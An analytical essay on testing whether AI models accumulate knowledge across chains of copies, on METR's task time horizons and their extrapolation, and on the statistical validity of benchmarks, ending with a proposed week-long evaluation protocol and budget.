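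In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested whether group size affects tool design. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video about how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried 15 times to draw one in a computer game. Nets earned more but were harder to make. Between attempts, students could see how others in their group had done and study one of their designs. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups developed more effective designs and improved them more often.

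Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. In reply, Derex, Beugin and colleagues argued that the answer depends on whether one analyses individuals or whole groups. The choice matters because a large group can have a higher top score even if its members learn nothing from each other. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 people working separately will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.6 for the best of two. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which people learned tasks such as tying complex knots. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes much greater progress in chains where each newcomer could learn from five people instead of one.

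### A faster wheel and no better theory

Improvement in a design doesn't show that anyone understands it better. In 2019, Derex and three colleagues gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in each chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their results.

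The average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum possible speed of about 154. The students also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass is at the start. Only 6 of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about it and worse on questions about the other, probably because they had tried a narrower range of wheels.

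Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes a critic, Morin, who says that imperfect understanding is still understanding and that the students avoided designs that were bad in both respects. His point about people is fair, but the experiment still gives AI testers a reason to be careful, because a chain of models could produce an excellent tool by keeping whatever happened to work. Testers therefore also need to ask the models to predict results they haven't observed.

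### Could one person have done it alone?

Progress along a chain may come simply from more attempts. Suppose that the quality of a paper plane is pure luck, a random number between 0 and 1, and that each builder passes on the best plane so far. The expected quality of the best of *n* planes is:

n/(n + 1)

The first builder's plane averages 0.5, and by the tenth builder the best plane averages 0.91. One person making ten planes would also average 0.91 for the best one, so the increase alone does not show cultural progress.

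Accumulation therefore requires later members of a chain to do better than both earlier members and one person working alone for the same total time. The ten people in one of Caldwell and Millen's chains had 50 minutes of building time between them, so the relevant comparison is one person who folds planes for 50 minutes. Caldwell and Millen reported no such comparison, and the wheel experiment didn't include a student with 25 attempts.

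Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, compared chains of four people with individuals working alone, using 570 participants. Participants combined simple items into tools, and tools into virtual totem poles. People in the chains worked for 25 minutes each and inherited a record of the recipes their predecessors had found. The lone workers had four 25-minute sessions on separate days and kept their own records. Both groups improved from session to session, but after 100 minutes the lone workers were ahead by about 285 points (95% confidence interval 147 to 423).

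Lone workers who rested between sessions did better than the chains, mainly because they had more practice. By the fourth session they needed about 3 minutes to rebuild what they had inherited, while the fourth person in a chain needed almost 9, which left much less time to invent anything. Other people worked alone for 50 minutes without a break. They got tired, tried fewer combinations in the second half, and did no better than the chains had done after 50 minutes.

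Derex and colleagues doubt that equal total time is a fair standard, because it gives one person far more practice than anyone in the chain. They also note that real culture is claimed to exceed what an isolated person could achieve in a lifetime, which no short experiment can test. They are right that people in a chain that loses this comparison may still have learned from one another. But a test without the comparison can't distinguish culture from a long period of individual work, which short tests of AI already measure.

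Chains of people can do better when the task suits them. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) organised 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. Players completed about 1.5 more levels across the ten games with each generation. In most games, the chains matched but did not beat people who played alone with unlimited lives, reaching the same level in roughly the same number of lives, although each new player in a chain had to start again from the first level.

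### Chains of copies

The same procedure works for AI. The tester gives the task to a fresh copy of a model with a limited context (the text it can take into account at once) and stops it after a fixed number of moves. The next copy receives only the notes and tools that the previous copy left. For comparison, a single copy keeps its entire history and gets as many moves as the whole chain. Boredom is not a problem, and the tester can control exactly what each copy receives.

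Tools may prove more useful than notes. In the totem experiment, people inherited recipes and had to rebuild everything, whereas the next copy can immediately run a program that an earlier copy wrote. As with the wheel, though, it can use the program without understanding it.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, built the comparison with a lone learner into their definition of success:

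score of generation G after T steps > score of one agent after G × T steps

The agents were small reinforcement-learning programs, not language models. They had to learn a sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, or find a short route between cities they couldn't fully observe. Newcomers could watch an agent from the previous generation, but less and less often, and then had to act alone.

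On all three tasks, the generations beat the single long-lived agent. In one version of the digit task, each generation trained from scratch, and after one round of inheritance, a generation outperformed an agent that had trained five times as long. Cook and colleagues think the long-lived agent settled on a mediocre strategy too early. Resetting part of its network during training improved its performance, which supports this explanation. In another version of the digit task, agents that had trained with a teacher that was nearly always right did worse later, apparently because they relied on the teacher too much.

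This meets the strict definition of success, but the tasks were narrow and the agents had some help. Several agents learned in parallel in each generation, and the researchers' program picked the best one for the next generation to watch. The formula includes only one agent's experience per generation. A stricter comparison would also run several lone agents and keep the best.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of language models. It uses 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, lamps show how two dials should be set, and an agent that presses the right buttons in the wrong order may reach the end of its life without finding out why it failed. An agent can earn up to five marks in each life. The layout changes between lives but the rules don't, so remembering a route doesn't help. In a chain, eight agents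 play one life each and pass on a note of at most 300 characters. The lone agent plays all eight lives and remembers everything.

| Model | No information | Chain | Lone agent | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
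| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

The scores for chains and lone agents are averages over the last four lives. Every model's chain learned something but did worse than its lone agent. The eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a lone agent after four lives, or after fewer lives for two of the weaker models. By the definition above, none of these chains accumulated culture.

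Liu then changed one condition at a time to find out where knowledge was lost. GPT-6.1 Sol's chains averaged 1.65 on the ten worlds where they lost most. Letting the writer of each note also read the full record of all earlier lives raised the average to 3.47, although the next player still received only 300 characters. Giving each new player the full record raised it to 4.29, about the same as the lone agent's 4.24. Fresh copies can therefore use other copies' experience well, and most of the loss comes from summarising summaries. An agent may observe something it can't explain and leave it out of its note, so the next agent, which might have explained it, never sees it.

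Liu chose those ten worlds for their large losses, so some of the losses were probably bad luck, which would exaggerate the recovery. Across all 56 worlds, Sol recovered about 60% of its loss when it had access to the records. This is still a large effect, and it suggests that a test of culture should include an archive. Caldwell and Millen did something similar when they left the old planes on display.

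The comparison also gives both sides the same number of lives, but not the same amount of computation. By the eighth life, the lone agent has seven complete records in its context, while the agent in the chain has one short note. A chain with the lone agent's computing budget could run for longer, and it might catch up, since the chains were still improving at the end.

Longer tasks pose a further difficulty because the lone agent's history can outgrow its context. The agent then has to continue from a summary, which puts it in the same position as a newcomer who inherits a note. The comparison between them is clear only while the full history fits, which is also when a model has the least need for culture.

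Two other experiments let agents interact in groups. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language models invented languages, and some of these passed to new agents, including agents that couldn't have constructed them alone. This resembles cross-generational participation. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a shared world built on each other's creations and formed institutions, but only when shared artefacts, limits on the agents' abilities and pressure from the environment were combined. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped developing. A growing body of artefacts meets the first half of the definition of accumulation, but to meet the second half, it would have to exceed what one agent could build with the same total budget.

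### What eight generations leave out

A paper plane flies through real air, which nobody designed for the experiment, whereas a simulated world has only the rules its author wrote. The complete rules of each of Liu's worlds fit into 300 characters, so a single agent can learn everything about a world, leaving nothing for a culture to add. Human technology kept growing partly because people kept discovering unexpected things about the physical world, often slowly. A farmer who tries a new crop, for example, waits months for the result.

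Copies of one model also differ much less than people do. Suppose each of eight people has an independent 30% chance of noticing a rule. The chance that at least one notices it is 94%. If eight copies of a model either all notice the rule or all miss it, the chance stays at 30%. Real copies fall in between, because their answers vary from run to run. A tester could mix different models, but the result would then describe the mixture rather than any one model.

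Eight generations cannot reproduce centuries of selection either, in which many societies tried different methods and people copied some and dropped others. A tester can run a hundred chains and let each new generation copy the best, as Cook and colleagues did within each generation. But then the tester's scoring rule determines which ideas survive, so the tester deserves some of the credit for the result.

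Short chains may also end before the hardest problem appears. In the totem experiment, rebuilding the inheritance took 20% of the session after one generation and 35% after three. If it kept rising at that rate, it would take up the whole session after about twelve generations, and progress would stop. People have dealt with this problem through schools, books and specialisation, none of which a chain of eight needs.

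### What the first copy already knows

The first member of a chain brings prior knowledge to the task. Caldwell and Millen noted that many of their participants had made paper planes before, while spaghetti towers were much newer to them. A language model has presumably read about both. If the first copy already knows a champion's design, later copies have little to add, and a lack of improvement along the chain wouldn't show whether the model can accumulate knowledge.

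Inventing the domain solves much of this problem. Liu's worlds use made-up words, and the tester can measure how much the model already knows. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without any notes and in 95.8% with a correct statement of the rules. So almost everything it needed was missing from its training data, or at least the model couldn't work it out in one life.

As with ARIA's simulated sciences, an invented domain can't remove the model's knowledge of how to run experiments. The worlds may also suit language models, because a coding agent helped draft them. A successful chain would therefore be evidence that a model can extend human culture into a new area, but not that models could have started a culture themselves.

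This matters less for a comparison with people, because the students who rolled wheels down a track had also spent years at school. People can play Liu's worlds through a graphical version with the same screens. A tester could run chains of people and lone players on the same rules to find out whether people lose as much between generations as the models do.

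## Checking a short test against long-run results

Any short test, including a chain of eight copies, needs a check against later results. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told Patel that models were doing very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact seemed to be "dramatically behind". If he was right, high scores on those evaluations were a poor predictor of economic impact.

Sutskever compared the models to the student who practises for 10,000 hours. Patel suggested that training on a vast amount of text already gives a model those hours, so nobody has to drill it deliberately. Sutskever doubted that this training has any human equivalent. He said that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the same mistakes. He also gave the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten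 hours, guided mostly by a sense of how badly it is going.

The economic lag is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, even though the motors worked well, because their owners had laid them out around steam engines. Companies may be just as slow to reorganise around AI. There is also good evidence of progress since Sutskever spoke. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

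### What a score has to forecast

Employers judge a reasoning test by checking how the people who took it do later, and testers could do the same with models. Few researchers do anything similar. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance and only 30% looked at the people using the system.

Suppose a tester gives a new two-day test to 15 models, and six months later measures how much useful work each has done for a group of companies. The correlation between the two is 0.7, which looks excellent next to the 0.22 to 0.51 that psychologists have estimated for reasoning tests and job performance. But 15 is a very small sample. The standard way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to another scale:

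z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

On Fisher's z scale, the standard error of a correlation is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. A correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.867, and with 15 models the 95% margin is 1.96/√12, or 0.566. Converting back to correlations gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.89. The chance that the higher scorer of two models will turn out more useful could therefore be anywhere from 59% to 85%. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.6 to 0.78 would take about 130 models.

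Even this assumes that the 15 models are independent. Five might be versions of Claude and another five versions of GPT, with much the same training data and methods within each family. If the 15 models provide only as much information as six independent ones, the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.96, so the test might be useless.

A test should also improve on cheaper forecasts, and the cheapest is a model's release date. If both the test score and the later usefulness correlate at 0.8 with release date, the correlation that remains after adjusting for date is:

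(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.17

In that case, the 0.7 is mostly due to both numbers rising over time. The tester can reduce this effect by comparing only models released within the same few months, but that makes the sample even smaller.

It is harder for a new test to improve on the predictions of existing benchmarks. Suppose an average of old benchmarks and the new test each correlate at 0.7 with the outcome, so each alone explains 49% of the variation. If the two correlate at 0.9 with each other, using both explains only 52%. If they correlate at 0.5, using both explains 65%, and the new test is well worth running. In Zhu's data, an average of other benchmarks already explained about 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, so a new test of the usual kind would probably add little.

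The outcome must also be a sound measurement. Caban describes a set of airline-booking tasks on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. Another study he cites compared language models acting as customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Most benchmarks lack this kind of check, which required real people but not years of waiting.

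### METR's time horizon

Most benchmark scores have no obvious meaning outside the benchmark. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a result in units of human work instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

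success rate = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. T is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, so the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day. With repairs and checks for cheating, the test takes at least one or two weeks. That is still fairly short, even though some of the tasks would take a person more than a day.

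METR counts something as a long task only if nobody can easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system for several hours is a better example of a long task, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Progress on this measure has been faster than informed people expected. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

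She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Opus 4.6 could do so many of METR's tasks that few remained beyond that point. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR's staff had to guess the human time for many of the longest ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

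Errors in the human task times can also distort the result. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for these errors might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

The scale is also uneven for shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, so a straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean steady progress.

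A horizon also applies to only one kind of work. In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen badly. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A model with a horizon of hours for software could therefore be far from Chollet's coffee-making robot.

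METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say in their title that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The 16-hour warning was about METR's older suite of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

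### From 16 hours to a year

Even with longer tasks, nobody is going to time hundreds of people on projects that last a year. Someone who wants to know about such projects has to extrapolate, and the philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to do it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, so that:

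success rate = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon T as the half-life. Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

With a horizon of 16 hours, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of success on a 48-hour task and roughly a 1 in 4 × 10^37 chance on a 2,000-hour task, which is about a year of full-time work. If the formula were right, an agent that passed 16-hour tests half the time would be useless for a year-long project.

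An agent that corrected its own errors would do much better on long tasks. At a horizon of 16 hours, about 4% of attempts fail in each hour. Suppose an agent makes the same mistakes but notices and repairs 90% of those that would otherwise end an attempt. Its failure rate would be a tenth as high, so its horizon would be 160 hours. It would complete 81% of 48-hour tasks, but still only about one in 5,800 year-long tasks. If it repaired 99% of these mistakes, it would complete 42% of the year-long tasks. Human technology has also relied on people noticing and repairing mistakes.

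People in METR's data also did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded 6% of the time at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord noted that this might show better recovery from mistakes. It might also come from averaging over people of different ability, since the attempts that last longest are mostly by the most able people.

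Hamilton (2026) then tried a formula in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is Ord's formula if k is 1, but if k is below 1, the failure rate falls with time. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong, and put the typical k at about 0.6.

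The choice of curve matters a great deal for long tasks. This table applies four curves to an agent with a 16-hour horizon. It uses METR's curve with b set to 1, the value that matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Curve | 48 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 12.5% | 1 in 4 × 10^37 |
| Falling rate, typical model (k = 0.6) | 26% | 1 in 285,000 |
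| Falling rate, people (k = 0.37) | 35% | 1.6% |
| METR's curve (b = 1) | 25% | 0.8% |

METR's curve and the falling rate for a typical model agree almost exactly at 48 hours but differ by a factor of more than 2,000 at 2,000 hours. The existing data don't show which is right, because Hamilton's formula fitted better for seven of the models he compared and METR's fitted better for the other seven.

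The falling rate may not show error correction, either. Ord's point about mixtures applies to tasks as well as people. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, the long tasks it completes will mostly be ones that suit it, and its failure rate will appear to fall even if it never repairs a mistake. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this happens. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same failure rate on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on less than 7% of the 90-minute tasks, and on even fewer of the longer ones.

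A tester could check for error correction directly by planting a mistake early in a long task and seeing whether the agent finds it. Without such evidence, a 16-hour horizon is a poor basis for predicting how the agent would perform on a year-long project.

Forecasts of future horizons have a similar weakness. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth patterns to METR's results, including steady, accelerating and levelling-off growth. The forecasts depend heavily on which pattern is chosen, and the data give little reason to prefer one over another.

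### Research tasks inside AI companies

Records of real work are a better check than a longer extrapolation. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Rates varied greatly with the type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

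We can roughly convert these figures to METR's scale. If the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and success follows the type of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is fast, but 2.2 hours is less than a fifth of METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6.

The energy and technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such gaps show that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that automatic marking favours tidy tasks, while real work is messy. He adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The rough calculation supports this, giving an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Both numbers are shaky, though, because they come from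 tasks more than ten times as long as those horizons.

Naam is probably right about the messiness, since METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests did. But part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI count hours. METR compares its agents with people who are new to a project. A job that takes a new hire eight hours might take the researcher who wrote the code two, so it could count as eight hours at METR and two at OpenAI. That alone would produce a fourfold difference without any failure to generalise.

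The researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. The rise in success understates the agents' progress if the researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn what the agents are good at and delegate more of that. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

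METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, looking for a larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it.

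This result is a partly circular check on benchmarks, because the outcome is itself a benchmark index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

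According to the report, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast. METR considered the estimates very weak evidence because they were casual answers to informal polls. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company wouldn't speed up by the same amount, because some of the work still has to wait for experiments and other people.

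### Problems that nobody has solved

Solving open problems is closer to the human record than office work is. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, tests models on 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), but it scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

The difference doesn't show that Astra was repeating stored answers on Tier 4. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems already knew the solutions, whereas mathematicians have so far failed to solve any of the 68, so Astra's two successes are remarkable. The 66 failures are hard to interpret because some of the problems may be too hard for any living mathematician, and $300 would pay a human expert for only a few hours.

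The successes need checking too. In October 2025 GPT-5 found solutions to several Erdős problems that a website listed as open, but the solutions were in published papers that the site's owner didn't know about. That was useful, but it is evidence of good searching rather than new mathematics. A problem may also have stayed open because hardly anyone tried it, in which case a fairly ordinary method might solve it.

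By late November, the blogger Zvi had reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. If the proof holds up, it would be very strong evidence that a model can help to reach mathematics far beyond its training data. It wouldn't show how much Alpoge contributed, or whether the same model could do comparable work in a field without a proof checker.

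Research in such a field has gone less well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This suggests that the agents' skill at programming experiments did not carry over to choosing experiments and interpreting the results. However, two cases are very few, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Many human attempts would also fail, since NeurIPS, the conference concerned, rejects roughly three quarters of submissions.

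METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to use for teaching models to choose a research direction. The models' weak judgement could therefore be what Sutskever described, a failure to carry skill from practised tasks to others. They could also have lacked context, since they have never worked at METR and may not know what its staff need. Giving the same brief to human researchers from outside METR would help to tell these explanations apart.

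### More code than software

Studies of people who use AI at work have the advantage of counting things somebody wanted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Someone who looked only at coding activity would have forecast far too large an effect. One explanation is that models write code well but can't do the rest of the job, which would be a failure of generalisation. But the numbers don't require it. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI lets programmers do that part 2.8 times as fast, which is a 180% increase. The remaining 64% takes as long as before, so a release takes:

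0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of the old time, and programmers can finish 30% more of them. The rest of the work may include agreeing what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with customers, and much of this depends on other people's schedules. A model that could do all of it might still not get the chance.

An even simpler explanation for the flat downloads is that demand for new software is limited. If every programmer releases 30% more, the average release will attract fewer users even if its quality stays the same. Downloads therefore depend on demand as well as on the model. To find out how much of the shortfall comes from the model, researchers would need to let some teams delegate the whole release to it, from the first customer request to the final fix, and compare them with teams that delegate only the code.

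## A design that runs in days

Studies of real work take months, and they often leave it unclear how much of a result comes from the model, as with the flat downloads. A tester who needs an answer within a week has to create suitable tasks instead. The following protocol illustrates one way to do this. Nobody has run it, and another tester could reasonably choose different numbers.

1. The developer freezes the model, so that it learns nothing more from training.
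2. The tester then generates families of tasks with hidden rules. The tasks in a family share their rules but look different.
3. Fresh copies of the model attempt each family alone, with no access to other copies' work.
4. Chains of fresh copies work on larger worlds, and each copy inherits the notes of earlier ones.
5. People who are new to the tasks do the same, both alone and in chains.

### Rules drawn after the freeze

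*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) is a good model for the families. It has 20 game templates, each of which can generate versions with different layouts, characters or details of the rules. Some rules contradict common sense, as in a game where stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. Ten of the games repeat the same version, while the other ten change what the player can observe but keep the core rule. The protocol needs games of the second kind, so that a player can't solve the second task in a family by repeating the moves that solved the first.

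Puzzles with fixed examples would be cheaper. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that one system cost $38.99 per puzzle, which would come to about $4,700 for 120 puzzles. But *DiG-bench* (2026) points out that tests of this kind can't measure how well a player chooses what to try next, and a newcomer to any field has to do that constantly.

Building the generator would take months, but the tester can do it in secret before the developer freezes the model. After the freeze, a public lottery draw supplies the random numbers that determine the rules. Because the families don't exist until then, the developer can't have trained on them, and the tester can't pick ones that favour a particular model. If the tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the generator's code before the draw, anyone can check later that the code didn't change.

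The tasks still have to go to the developer's computers. OpenAI offers a mode that retains no data, and ARC Prize used it for the official run of Land's system. The mode disabled the model's tools, and Land gives this as one reason the system scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles after scoring 76.1% on the public ones. A tester who uses such a mode should therefore run a few practice tasks to check that it doesn't weaken the model.

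### A timetable and a budget

| Day | Work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the model, harnesses and pass rule. Draw 40 families and 10 larger worlds that random play can't solve. | Small |
| 2–3 | Ten newcomers try each family. Keep the first 30 families that at least two people finish. | $7,000 |
| 4 | Fresh copies play the 30 families, twice in each of two harnesses. Control systems play them too. | $49,000 |
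| 5–6 | Chains of eight copies, and lone copies with eight turns, work on the 10 larger worlds. People do the same. | $60,000 |
| 7 | Apply the pass rule and publish the results. | Small |

The total is about $116,000, without the cost of staff or of building the generator.

The estimates for people use ARC Prize's rates. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, participants were paid $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and tried about nine games per session. Ten people on each of 40 families would need about 45 sessions. The human chains and lone players would need about 40 more. ARC Prize excluded some participants who rushed through many games and gave up on the hard ones, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus. Such players would make the human baseline too low, so the tester should explain the payments carefully.

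The model is far more expensive. For each family, the table uses GPT-6 Astra's cost per game on ARC-AGI-3, which was $475 in one harness and $340 in the other. For each turn in a larger world, it uses $340. These are rough guesses, because a family of four tasks may be shorter than an ARC-AGI-3 game, and a lone copy's later turns may cost more as its history grows.

All the runs on day 4 happen at once, with a limit of 24 hours, the same limit ARIA set for Albert. The chains take longer, up to two days, because each has eight turns of at most six hours and each copy has to wait for the one before. There is precedent for limits this short. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the organisers of a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 allowed eight hours for three games.

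The larger worlds must contain more rules than one copy can discover in a turn, or later copies will have nothing to add. Later copies also need to inherit more than a short note. In *Language and Experience* (2025), AI agents played ten games in chains of ten, and each agent passed a message to the next. Results improved in every game that the first agent hadn't already mastered, but in two games later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. A message could describe only one of two good strategies, which led the next agents away from the other. The protocol therefore gives each copy an archive of all earlier notes and records. Such an archive also restored much of what Liu's chains had lost.

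### Why 120 tasks can count as 48

Thirty families of four make 120 tasks, but a model that works out a family's rule will probably solve all four of its tasks. The results within a family are therefore correlated, and the sample carries less information than its size suggests. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

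design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 120 tasks carry as much information as 48 independent ones. At a score of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points, compared with the ±9 that a tester would report if they ignored the correlation.

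The margin depends heavily on how the tester divides the 120 tasks:

| Families × tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Margin at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 10 | 5.5 | 22 | ±21 |
| 30 × 4 | 2.5 | 48 | ±14 |
| 60 × 2 | 1.5 | 80 | ±11 |
| 120 × 1 | 1 | 120 | ±9 |

Adding tasks to the same 30 families hardly narrows the margin. Even a million tasks in each would be worth no more than 30/0.5 = 60 independent tasks, and the margin would still be above ±12. One task per family would be best for estimating the score alone, but the protocol uses four because it also has to show whether a player learns from one task to the next.

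The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated it for DROP, a benchmark in which several questions share each passage of text. The corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

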